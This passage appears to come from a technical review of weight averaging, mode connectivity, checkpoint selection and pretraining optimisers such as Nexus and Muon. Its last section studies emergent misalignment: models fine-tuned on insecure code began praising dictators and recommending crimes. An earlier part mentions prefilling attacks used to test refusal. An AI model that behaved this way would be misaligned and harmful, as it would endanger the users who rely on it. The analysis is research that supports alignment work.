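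The middle two parts follow from the formula for the variance of a mean. Averaging *M* predictions gives *M* variance terms and *M*(*M* − 1) covariance terms, all divided by *M*². If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.6, averaging 20 runs lowers the total from 1 to 0.62, and adding more runs cannot lower it below 0.6. Less similar runs have a lower covariance, but they may also be farther apart in weight space, which increases the locality error.

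Ramé and colleagues varied the learning rate, regularisation, data order, image augmentation and number of training steps between runs. In one set of experiments, they started the new output layer from random weights. In the other, they first trained that layer with the rest of the network frozen, then used the trained layer to start every run. The table shows average accuracy on DomainBed, in per cent.

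| Method | Random output layer | Output layer fitted first |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Average of checkpoints from one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Greedy weight average of up to 20 runs | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Uniform weight average of 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Uniform weight average of 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging within one run. When the output layer was fitted first, averaging within a run gained 1.5 points over the best ordinary run, and averaging 20 separate runs added another 0.5. Averaging five separate runs was enough to reach 67.1 per cent. The 60-run average also used three different training and validation splits, so its advantage is not due only to the number of runs.

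The measurements support the role of diversity. Networks from separate runs differed more in their mistakes than checkpoints from one run did, and averaging helped more when the mistakes differed more. But diversity helped only within limits. The runs that averaged well had learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. When Ramé and colleagues drew learning rates from a range extending to about 0.0003 and varied the other settings more widely, the average could be worse than the networks in it. The same happened when the runs began with different output layers.

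### Training every point on the line

All these methods average networks after training and depend on the networks already being connected. Another option is to make the connection part of the training objective. The simplest way is to pick a random point on the line between two networks at each step and lower its loss by moving both ends. Gregory Benton and colleagues extended the idea from lines to simplexes (triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents). They trained several solutions, added others to connect them, and continued training until the whole simplex had low loss. They then averaged the predictions of networks sampled from the simplex.

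Wang and colleagues use a related objective in MERGETUNE to restore what CLIP loses in fine-tuning. Let $\hat w_1$ be the pretrained solution and $\hat w_2$ the fine-tuned one. They look for a third solution, *w*, with a low-loss line to each:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_\alpha\Big[L_1\big(\hat w_1 + \alpha(w-\hat w_1)\big) + L_2\big(\hat w_2 + \alpha(w-\hat w_2)\big)\Big].$$

Here $L_1$ is the pretraining loss, $L_2$ is the fine-tuning loss, and $\alpha$ is a random position between 0 and 1. Computing $L_1$ would require CLIP's pretraining data, which are not public. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate it near $\hat w_1$. They assume that the gradient there is zero and that the loss curves upwards equally in every direction, with strength $\mu$. The pretraining loss at position $\alpha$ then exceeds its value at $\hat w_1$ by $\frac{\mu\alpha^2}{2}\lVert w-\hat w_1\rVert^2$. This gives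 the objective that they actually use:

$$L(w) = L_2(w) + \lambda\lVert w-\hat w_1\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha\, L_2\big(\hat w_2+\alpha(w-\hat w_2)\big).$$

The new objective replaces the line to the pretrained solution with a penalty on distance from that solution. It never measures the loss along the line, so it cannot detect a barrier there.

### Accuracy on trained and new classes

Wang and colleagues tested MERGETUNE on 11 image datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and satellite views. They trained on half the classes in each dataset, with 16 images per class, and tested on both halves. Their main starting point was CoOp, which leaves CLIP's two networks fixed and learns a few vectors that replace the words "a photo of a". They summarised accuracy *a* on trained classes and *b* on new ones with the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is high only when both are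 high.

| Method | Trained classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% | 71.7 |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% | 71.7 |
| CoOp, then MERGETUNE | 80.8% | 74.0% | 77.2 |
| KgCoOp | 80.7% | 73.6% | 77.0 |

MERGETUNE recovers nearly all the accuracy that CoOp loses on new classes, but loses about 2 points on trained ones. TIES and DARE, which merge models without further training, did worse than CoOp alone, with harmonic means of 66.3 and 70.6.

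The last row suggests that the line contributes little to this result. KgCoOp is an earlier method that trains the same kind of vectors with a penalty for moving away from CLIP. Wang and colleagues note that MERGETUNE reduces to KgCoOp when $\beta$ is 0, which removes the line from the objective. Their scores differ by only 0.2 points.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from the line here. In CoOp, the line connects two sets of class vectors, and CLIP's score for a class is the dot product of its vector and the image's vector. The scores are therefore linear in the class vectors, and cross-entropy is convex in the scores. Apart from the effect of rescaling the vectors to unit length, this means the line cannot have a barrier, so if both ends classify the trained classes well, every point between them does too.

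An experiment in Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, supports this reading. They reran CoOp on four of the datasets and obtained an average harmonic mean of 79.5. Further training with the line term gave 79.3 without the distance penalty and 81.5 with it. Their rerun of CoOp also beat the published version, which averages 76.2 on the same datasets. Against this stronger baseline, MERGETUNE gained 2 points rather than the 5.5 implied by the published figures.

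The line could matter more when all of CLIP's weights are fine-tuned, because the outputs are then no longer linear in the weights. On the ImageNet tests, MERGETUNE averaged 62.3 per cent over the five related datasets, compared with 60.6 for plain interpolation, and the two had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet itself. Interpolating between the MERGETUNE network and CLIP raised the average to 62.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues say that their method beats CLIP in every case. It did with full fine-tuning, but when they trained only the output layer, it scored below CLIP on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

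### Two prompts instead of one

Marouf and colleagues argue that a single prompt, which is a set of learned vectors, has to compromise between accuracy on the trained classes and closeness to CLIP. Their method, decoupled mode connectivity (DMC), trains two copies of the fine-tuned prompt. The specialised prompt learns to classify the training images, while the loss penalises the general prompt for moving away from CLIP. A third part of the loss trains random mixtures of the two prompts' class vectors to classify the training images too. At test time, DMC uses a fixed mixture, with 20 per cent from the specialised prompt and 80 per cent from the general one.

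At the end of MERGETUNE's training, the gradients of the two aims pointed in opposing directions in all eight cases measured. This is weak evidence for using two prompts, because the gradients must cancel at the minimum of any weighted sum of two losses, whether or not a better method exists. The size of the conflict also did not predict how much DMC improved the result, which leaves DMC's accuracy as the evidence for it.

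Over three seeds, DMC's average harmonic mean across the 11 datasets was 77.2 when it started from CoOp, compared with 76.5 for MERGETUNE in the same setup. When they started from KgCoOp, DMC averaged 76.8 and MERGETUNE 76.4. The largest gain was 2.3 points on the satellite images, where the results varied by almost 4 points from seed to seed.

DMC's separate accuracies on trained and new classes are available only for the best of three seeds. Starting from CoOp, they were about 83.7 and 74.9 per cent. The MERGETUNE figures in the same comparison, 80.8 and 74.0 per cent, are identical to those Wang and colleagues published, so the comparison may favour DMC.

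The distance penalty was again essential. Without it, the two prompts converged to nearly the same solution, and the average on four datasets fell from 81.8 to 78.1, below CoOp's 79.5. DMC was of little benefit to MMA, which trains small added layers instead of a prompt, because the two endpoints stayed almost identical even with the penalty.

However, the general prompt did more than preserve CLIP, as training the mixtures had apparently also given it useful information about the task. When Marouf and colleagues replaced it with CLIP's original class vectors and retrained the specialised prompt, the harmonic mean fell by 2.5 points on flowers and 7.4 on satellite images. The best mixture depends on the new classes, and accuracy on the trained classes alone is not enough to identify it. But the fixed 20 per cent, chosen on two of the datasets, was on average only 0.2 points below the best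 choice on eight others.

### A shared bias survives averaging

New classes and new image styles test whether a network has kept general knowledge, but not whether it relies on a spurious cue. The linear model of shape and cue shows what averaging does to such a cue. Suppose three runs put weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on the cue, and the remaining 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the shape. On an image whose cue points to the wrong class, the output should be 1, but the runs give −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8, so all three are wrong.

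The average of the three runs puts a weight of 0.8 on the cue and outputs −0.6, which is also wrong. Its squared error is 2.56, compared with a mean of 2.59 for the individual runs. Averaging removed the variation between the runs, which was only 1 per cent of the error. Averaging in a thousand more runs from the same training procedure would leave the cue's weight near 0.8.

Averaging works better when only a minority of the runs rely on the cue. With cue weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the third run gets the image wrong. The average has a weight of 0.4, so it outputs 0.2 and gets the image right. But even the BERT runs in the better cluster mostly followed the lexical overlap shortcut, so their average would probably follow it too.

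Ramé and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They divide the bias on new data into two parts. One comes from correlation shift, where the same input has a different right answer in the new data. The other comes from inputs of a kind that never appeared in training, such as boats on roads when every boat in the training data was on water. Averaging more runs from the same procedure reduces neither part. It does help with diversity shift, their term for a change in the inputs themselves, to the extent that unfamiliar inputs make the runs disagree. In a simplified model of a wide network, they prove that this disagreement grows with a measure of the distance between the training and test inputs.

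They report that weight averaging fails on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label is reversed at test time. The five datasets behind their DomainBed results mainly involve diversity shift, a change in the inputs rather than in how they relate to the labels, so the gains on that benchmark are not evidence that averaging removes spurious cues.

Mixing in a network that does not use the cue can reduce the bias. If one network gives the cue a weight of 0.8 and the other gives it 0, the mixture classifies the image correctly once the second network's share exceeds 37.5 per cent. WiSE-FT could work this way if the network learned to rely on the cue during fine-tuning, but not if the pretrained network already relied on it.

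Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of runs deliberately trained to differ. Some runs used ordinary training, some used blends of images from different domains (Mixup), and some used a penalty that makes the network's features statistically similar across domains (Coral). On OfficeHome's artistic images, averages of runs with a single objective scored 67.3 to 67.8 per cent, and an average of runs from all three objectives scored 68.4. The test images differed from the training images mainly in style, so this small gain does not show whether mixing objectives would make the averaged network rely less on a particular cue.

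The runs that would most reduce an averaged model's reliance on a cue may also be the hardest to average. DiWA cannot use differences between runs that break their linear connection, and Lubana and colleagues found a barrier between classifiers with and without a planted cue. An ensemble avoids this problem because it averages predictions rather than weights, but Yunis's results suggest that different features help only if they are useful on the new data.

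## Can pretraining be steered towards solutions that generalise better?

Fine-tuning and averaging both start from a pretrained network, so their results depend on what that network has already learned. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Developers track its progress mainly by its loss, but runs with nearly the same loss can generalise differently, as Yang and Park found with small transformers. Developers can also miss changes within a single run. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that the overall loss falls smoothly while the loss on individual texts suddenly rises or falls.

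Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found sudden changes in how models answer questions, which they call mode-hopping. "Mode" here means a kind of behaviour, such as copying a shallow pattern or solving the task, whereas in "mode connectivity" it means a minimum of the loss.

### Six tests of shallow patterns

Wen and colleagues tested two families of language model, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The models were trained on 9 to 90 times the amount of data recommended for their size under a standard rule, so the results cannot be due to too little training.

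In each test, a tempting pattern leads away from the intended answer. All but the intuitive-answer test put solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | Example of a prompt | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" exchanged | The usual label | The exchanged label |
| Repetitive answer | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then one that does not | 83 | The solution to the last problem |
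| Successive answer | Subtractions with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, then one that breaks the series | The next number in the series | The result of the subtraction |
| Truthy answer | Obviously true or false claims, then a surprising one | What sounds true | What is true |
| Intuitive answer | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball | The ball costs 10 cents | The ball costs 5 cents |
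| Multi-hop persona | About 90 to 100 minor facts about an unnamed historical figure | No fixed wrong answer | Further facts, such as the name of the person's doctor |

On one version of the successive-answer test, OLMo3-32B scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Scores on the other tests also swung in both model families. Smaller models more often followed the shallow pattern throughout training. For example, OLMo3-7B stayed near 0 per cent on a letter-counting version of the repetitive-answer test.

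The persona results probably exaggerate the swings. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B identified Adolf Hitler from the facts about 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on further questions varied between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints. The test has only five questions per person, so a change on one question can move the score by 20 points.

The model as a whole does not switch between copying and reasoning. On the flipped-answer test, a checkpoint's accuracy on one set of film reviews correlated at only 0.43 with its accuracy on another, and almost not at all with its accuracy at sorting questions by topic. The correlation was strong only between paraphrased versions of the same dataset. Correlations were generally higher in the larger models.

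### Can noise explain the swings?

Wen and colleagues first checked whether the models' performance was unstable in general. On ten ordinary datasets without a misleading pattern, accuracy stayed steady through pretraining. They averaged every result over four random seeds. For all but the persona test, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so a badly formatted reply could not count as a mistake.

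Accuracy can jump when the underlying probabilities change only slightly. To check whether the swings came from the choice of metric, they also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the shallow one, and this difference swung too.

Even so, a modest change inside the model may cause a large swing in probability, since a general circuit can be present without determining the answers, as in grokking. For example, one circuit might add 5 to the score of the next number in the series, while the arithmetic circuit adds 7 to the score of the correct result. If these are the only two possible answers and the arithmetic circuit's contribution falls to 3, the probability of the correct result falls from 0.88 to 0.12. Because every question in the test has the same structure, the model could then go from getting nearly all of them right to getting them all wrong.

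Another possibility was that each training step moves the weights from one side of a narrow valley in the loss to the other. To test this, Wen and colleagues took a checkpoint with 32 billion weights, restored the optimiser's internal state and trained it for one step on random pretraining text. The probabilities hardly changed, even at a learning rate of 0.01, which rules out instability from one step to the next. But the checkpoints in the example are 20 billion tokens apart, usually hundreds or thousands of steps, so slower drift remains possible.

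Finally, Wen and colleagues averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints of OLMo3-32B and repeated the successive-answer test. The swings became smaller but did not disappear. A change that lasts through most of the five checkpoints would survive averaging, and the team takes this result as evidence against ordinary optimisation noise. The evidence is weak, because noise would also produce smaller swings. Averaging five independent random values still leaves about 45 per cent of their spread. Averages of 10 or 20 checkpoints would be more informative, because independent noise should keep shrinking.

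Their own explanation is that circuits compete for limited capacity. The model learns shallow circuits early, general circuits have to displace them, and the data in each stretch of training may determine which ones dominate. This would explain why the swings appear on harder tasks in large models than in small ones. However, the developers had shuffled the training data, so any two stretches of 20 billion tokens should contain almost the same mixture. The explanation therefore requires small differences between stretches to have large effects.

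The earlier blog version of *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (May 2026) defined modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". The later paper does not use that definition. In both versions, the evidence comes from the models' answers, and nobody has yet identified the circuits.

### Do the swings cross a loss barrier?

Wen and colleagues did not measure any loss barriers. They found that the pretraining loss looked stable from checkpoint to checkpoint, but this does not show what the loss is on the line between two checkpoints. That loss would be simple to measure for the checkpoints that scored 81 and 0 per cent, which would need no permutation alignment because they come from the same run.

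Indirect evidence suggests that there would be little or no barrier. Developers of large language models often average checkpoints from one pretraining run, which would fail if high loss separated them. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance tested such averaging on models with up to 200 billion weights. For a model that has 100 billion weights and uses 10 billion of them per token, the best spacing between checkpoints was about 80 billion tokens, four times the distance between the OLMo3 checkpoints. The two model families differ in architecture and training, so this result is a reason to expect a connection but doesn't establish one.

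If the expectation is right, a network that solves the subtractions and one that only continues the series lie in the same connected region of the loss landscape. Measuring the barrier between them would then fail to distinguish them, as it does for the linear model of shape and cue.

### What checkpoint merging improves

Li, Ma and colleagues got clearly better models by averaging about ten checkpoints while the learning rate stayed constant. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the score rose from 54.3 to 61.6 for the 100-billion-weight model and from 31.1 to 36.6 for a 13-billion-weight model. Averaging more checkpoints helped once training was well advanced. Early in training, using widely spaced checkpoints made the average worse because the weights were still changing fast.

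They explain the gain by treating the loss near a minimum as a bowl. If $\delta_i$ is the displacement of checkpoint *i* from the minimum and *H* describes the curvature, the loss of checkpoint *i* exceeds the minimum by $\tfrac12\delta_i^{\top}H\delta_i$. Averaging the checkpoints cancels opposing displacements. In a bowl, averaging any set of different checkpoints gives a lower loss than their mean loss. Complementary displacements, which they argue make merging work, only increase this gain.

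This account also predicts that merging stops helping once the learning rate has been lowered, as developers usually do near the end of pretraining. The weights then settle close to the bottom of the bowl, leaving little variation to average out. Li, Ma and colleagues split one run into two branches and trained each on another 250 billion tokens, one with a constant learning rate and one with a falling rate. The average of checkpoints from the constant-rate branch performed about as well as the falling-rate branch. *WSM* (2025) converts schedules for lowering the learning rate into approximately equivalent weights for averaging checkpoints.

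Reports on individual models fit this pattern. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), merging adds 2 to 4 points to average accuracy on 12 benchmarks while the learning rate is constant, but almost nothing by the end of the final phase, in which the rate falls over 5 trillion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 merged versions with the best single checkpoint and does not regard merging as a decisive source of capability. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is more positive. The released base model is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, which are only about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and the report states that such averages are consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in them.

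Li, Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned models from merged and ordinary checkpoints. Starting from a merged checkpoint only sometimes gave better results. Merging during pretraining therefore seems to have much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, and there is little sign that it makes a model generalise differently after further training.

### Choosing an earlier checkpoint

If generalisation rises and falls during pretraining, a developer could choose a checkpoint where it is high instead of the last one. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one with consistently high scores on their tests and one with consistently low scores, from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, and gave both the same further training.

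In one experiment, an earlier and a later checkpoint were both fine-tuned on mathematics and tested on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent and the later one 29.8. In the other experiment, both were fine-tuned on 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tested with prefilling attacks, in which someone writes the first words of a harmful reply and the model should break off and refuse. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53 per cent of the time and the later one 21 per cent.

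They then tested more checkpoints near these two, as well as the final checkpoints from pretraining and from mid-training, a later stage of training on selected data. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens still generalised best, although further training improved performance on data like that used for fine-tuning. But the evidence that the toy tests can predict such results comes mainly from two checkpoints chosen for their extreme scores. A stronger test would fine-tune many randomly chosen checkpoints and correlate their toy scores with the results. Wen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers, but abandoned it because the models' written reasoning quickly became very short.

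There is independent evidence that a later checkpoint can be a worse starting point. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an older and smaller model, after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to pretraining for too long. If they are right, stopping earlier would help, but if performance instead swings between checkpoints, a developer would need to test checkpoints individually.

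The starting checkpoint can even change the direction of fine-tuning's effect. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the same examples of insecure code. Such narrow fine-tuning can cause broadly harmful behaviour, which is known as emergent misalignment. They measured how the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions changed. Some checkpoints became more misaligned, while others became slightly safer. Testing one checkpoint is therefore not enough to show how a model family responds to such data.

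### Selecting the pretraining data

Wen and colleagues also tried to control the swings directly. They identified stretches of data from the original run that had come before a rise or a fall on one version of the successive-answer test. They sorted these into one set that had favoured copying the series and another that had favoured solving the subtractions. They continued pretraining an intermediate OLMo3-32B checkpoint on each set, and on a random sample for comparison.

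With random data, the model kept switching between the two behaviours. With either selected set, it settled on the intended behaviour. This supports the claim that data affect which behaviour the model settles on, and it is the study's only intervention on pretraining. But the trial was small, with one checkpoint and one test, and the data were selected using that same test. Since accuracy on different datasets is often only weakly correlated, data chosen to improve subtraction may not help with film reviews or resistance to prefilling attacks.

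### Why the minima of different data sources might matter

*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the optimiser instead of the data. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and training minimises the average of their losses. The resulting weights may be close to the weights that would be best for each source alone, or far from them. Chen and colleagues argue that solutions close to all of these weights generalise better, even if the average loss is the same.

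Their argument is simplest when the loss on each source *k* is a bowl with the same depth *c* and curvature *a*:

$$L_k(\theta) = c + \frac{a}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_k\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the minima $\theta_k$ are random draws with variance $\sigma^2$. Training on *K* sources then leads to the mean of their minima, which is on average a little closer to those *K* minima than to the minimum of a new source. The expected training loss is $c + \frac{a}{2}\sigma^2(1-\frac1K)$, and the expected loss on a new source is $c + \frac{a}{2}\sigma^2(1+\frac1K)$, which is higher by $a\sigma^2/K$. Of two solutions with the same training loss, the one whose minima lie closer together has the lower expected loss on new data.

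The difference shrinks as the number of sources grows, and Chen and colleagues note that pretraining often uses more than 50. The argument also assumes that the new task resembles the pretraining sources, so it offers no protection against a spurious cue that appears in all of them. The sources' minima could be very close together at weights that rely on the cue.

### How Nexus works

Finding the minimum for every source at each step would take far too much compute, so Nexus is designed to make the gradients of different sources point in similar directions. Each update has four parts.

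1. Copy the current weights into a second, inner model.
2. Take a batch of text, compute the inner model's gradient, and move its weights a fixed distance against that gradient. Repeat this with several batches, computing each gradient at the new position.
3. Treat the inner model's total movement as if it were an ordinary gradient, and pass it to a standard optimiser such as AdamW, which updates the main model.
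4. Discard the inner model's position and start again from the updated weights.

The order of the small steps is what produces the effect. Take two batches with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, and for simplicity let each inner step be $\gamma$ times the gradient. The second gradient comes from a point that the first step has already moved, so it contains a correction that depends on both batches. Averaged over the two possible orders, the quantity that goes to the optimiser is approximately

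$$\gamma(g_1+g_2) - \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2).$$

The optimiser steps in the opposite direction to this quantity, so the first term lowers both losses and the second raises the dot product of their gradients, which is large when the gradients are long and point the same way.

A large dot product between gradients is not always desirable. If the two losses are $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\frac12(\theta+1)^2$, the dot product of their gradients is $\theta^2-1$, which is lowest at the best compromise, $\theta=0$, and grows as $\theta$ moves away. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Nexus based on the dot product slowed training. They therefore scale each gradient to a fixed length, which replaces the dot product with cosine similarity.

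However, cosine similarity is a poor measure of distance at the end of training. In this example, it is −1 everywhere between the two minima, and would still be −1 if they were a thousand times farther apart. The theorem that Chen and colleagues use to link similar gradients to nearby minima also depends on the gradients' size.

In practice, Nexus uses successive batches in place of separate sources, on the assumption that two batches will usually contain different kinds of text. It adds almost no computation, because ordinary training computes these gradients anyway, but it needs extra memory for the inner model.

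### Does Nexus improve generalisation?

Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion weights on ByteDance's own data. The table shows the largest model in three set-ups. The learning rate is constant for most of training and then falls in the first two, and follows a cosine curve in the third. The benchmark averages cover eight tests, including GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH500 (harder mathematics) and GPQA.

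| Set-up | Optimiser | Pretraining loss | Average benchmark loss | Average accuracy | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 1.606 | 1.633 | 37.1% | 44% | 32% | 32.8% |
| Standard | Nexus | 1.602 | 1.601 | 40.3% | 59% | 40% | 29.6% |
| Twice the data | AdamW | 1.591 | 1.623 | 38.0% | 54% | 33% | 23.4% |
| Twice the data | Nexus | 1.588 | 1.593 | 41.7% | 62% | 33% | 20.3% |
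| Cosine schedule | AdamW | 1.526 | 1.572 | 41.0% | 60% | 32% | 26.6% |
| Cosine schedule | Nexus | 1.528 | 1.541 | 43.4% | 59% | 41% | 30.5% |

The average benchmark loss fell by about 0.03 each time, while the pretraining loss changed by 0.004 or less. This is good evidence that equal pretraining loss does not guarantee equal performance elsewhere. The gain in average accuracy also grew with model size, from 0.8 points for the smallest model to 3.2 for the largest. Accuracies on individual benchmarks are less reliable. The 15-point gain on GSM8K disappears with the cosine schedule, and GPQA accuracy falls in two of the three set-ups.

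The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Chen and colleagues located the nearest minimum for each task by training the finished models further on that task alone, and measured how far the weights moved. With Nexus, the distance fell by 0.8 per cent for the pretraining data, 2.7 per cent for GSM8K and less than 1 per cent for most other tests. It rose slightly for MBPP, a set of programming problems. On GSM8K, where accuracy improved most, the gradients were on average less similar to the pretraining gradients with Nexus than with AdamW.

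Greater gradient similarity did not always improve accuracy either. Raising the inner step size from 0.01 to 0.10 increased both gradient similarity and average accuracy. Raising it to 0.40 increased similarity further, but the pretraining loss rose to 1.622 and average accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent.

Nexus also gives every batch the same influence on an update, whereas ordinary training gives more influence to batches with large gradients. This could help kinds of text that are scarce in the data. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of mathematics from 10 to 70 per cent, Nexus's benefit for mathematics shrank and its benefit for general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. They tested normalisation alone and found no benefit, but they used only one gradient per update, so the test could not show the effect of weighting several batches equally. A better control would keep the inner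 model fixed while computing each batch's gradient, then normalise each gradient separately and add them up.

Wen and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity predicts which OLMo3 and Apertus checkpoints generalise well. For each dataset, they looked for the layers where similarity and generalisation were most strongly related. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.40 in one layer and −0.95 in another. Averaged over 14 datasets, the best positive correlations for the measures they tried were little better than the 0.4 that a random measure achieved when they chose its layer in the same way. The result does not refute Nexus, because they compared gradients between test examples, not between pretraining sources, but it casts doubt on gradient similarity as a general sign of good generalisation.

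### Close minima and connected solutions

Chen and colleagues measure distances and gradients, not loss barriers. Closeness in their sense concerns one trained network and the minima of several losses, one for each source or task, whereas connectivity concerns whether a single loss stays low between two networks.

Neither closeness nor connectivity implies the other. In the bowl model, the minima of two sources can be any distance apart without a barrier between them, because the average of two bowls is another bowl. The loss $(1-100w^2)^2$ is zero at *w* = 0.1 and *w* = −0.1, which are close together, but it rises to 1 at the midpoint. So the benefits of Nexus, whatever their cause, are not evidence that a developer can improve generalisation by making solutions connected.

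### How AdamW and Muon affect connectivity

The optimiser can also influence which solutions training reaches. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adapts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* uses earlier results showing that, with weight decay of strength $\lambda$, AdamW can only settle where the size of each weight is at most $1/\lambda$, while Muon can only settle where the largest singular value of each matrix is at most $1/\lambda$.

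For relu networks with one sufficiently wide hidden layer, the paper proves that all perfect solutions within the AdamW limit form one connected set, as do all those within the Muon limit, though the connecting paths may be curved. The two sets may overlap or be separate, depending on the amount of weight decay. In a network with only two hidden units, every path between them can pass through a loss of at least 0.5. Each set contains every perfect solution within its limit, including many that the optimiser may never reach.

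Small GPT-2 models showed no such separation in the paper's experiments. After alignment, the straight line between two AdamW models had an average barrier of 0.26 to 0.45 on five text collections, compared with 0.18 to 0.43 for two Muon models. Adding one trained bend to the path lowered these barriers to 0.06 or less. A bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model was about as good, with losses of 3.51 and 3.48 at the ends and no more than 3.55 at the points shown between them.

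The weights still changed considerably along that path. Their stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over its singular values, rose from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. The experiments measured only loss and singular values, so it is unknown whether the models also learned different features.

Chen and colleagues compared how Muon and AdamW generalise. Muon lowered the pretraining loss of their 3-billion-weight model by 0.029 and raised average benchmark accuracy by 2.3 points. But when they plotted benchmark loss against pretraining loss, the curves for Muon and AdamW almost coincided, so Muon's advantage came from fitting the pretraining data better. Combining Nexus with Muon slowed training and gave worse benchmark results than Nexus with AdamW.

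## Does connectivity explain or prevent broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave harmfully on subjects the examples never mention. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and its direction varied between pretraining checkpoints in the tests by Wen and colleagues. As with a spurious cue, more than one rule fits the training data. A model trained on insecure code could learn only to write insecure code, or it could learn to be harmful in general. If a loss barrier separates these solutions, connectivity might help explain why training reaches one and not the other.

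### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to behave well, on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a seemingly naive user asks for code, and the reply contains a security flaw, such as unsafe file permissions, without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

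They also ran two controls. A model fine-tuned on secure code for the same requests stayed aligned. A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code, with requests that presented it as material for a security course, showed far less broad misalignment. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and the apparent intent behind it seems to matter.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

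In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it uncommon in other models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, with two random seeds each, and looked for a significant difference in alignment between the two. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed one with both seeds. Three other models showed one with a single seed. Nadaf's own fine-tunes of a 14-billion-weight model did not reproduce the contrast between plain insecure code and the security-course version. The models trained on plain insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and those trained on the security-course version gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

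### Narrow and broad solutions

Let *D* be the narrow training data. Narrow and broad solutions both have low loss on *D*, but a narrow solution answers other questions well, while a broad one answers them harmfully. The question is whether a barrier separates them, meaning that the loss on *D* rises along the straight line between their weights. This loss doesn't measure answers to other questions, so misbehaviour on those questions can change a lot along the line without creating a barrier.

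A model with two weights shows how this could happen. The weight *g* raises the score of harmful answers on every subject, and *n* raises only the score of insecure code. Suppose *g* has twice as much effect, so that fine-tuning adds 2*g* + *n* to the score of insecure code and 2*g* to the score of harmful answers elsewhere. Before fine-tuning, both weights are 0, secure code leads by 1 and good answers to other questions lead by 2. The loss on a coding example is

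$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-(2g+n-1)}\big).$$

Gradient descent raises *g* twice as fast as *n*. At (*g*, *n*) = (0.8, 0.4), the score of insecure code has risen by 2.0, which is more than the 1 needed for the model to prefer it. The score of harmful answers to other questions has risen by 1.6, which is less than the 2 needed, so the model still answers those questions well. The loss is 0.31, so training continues. At (1.2, 0.6), the loss is 0.13 and the score of harmful answers to other questions has risen by 2.4, so the model is now broadly misaligned.

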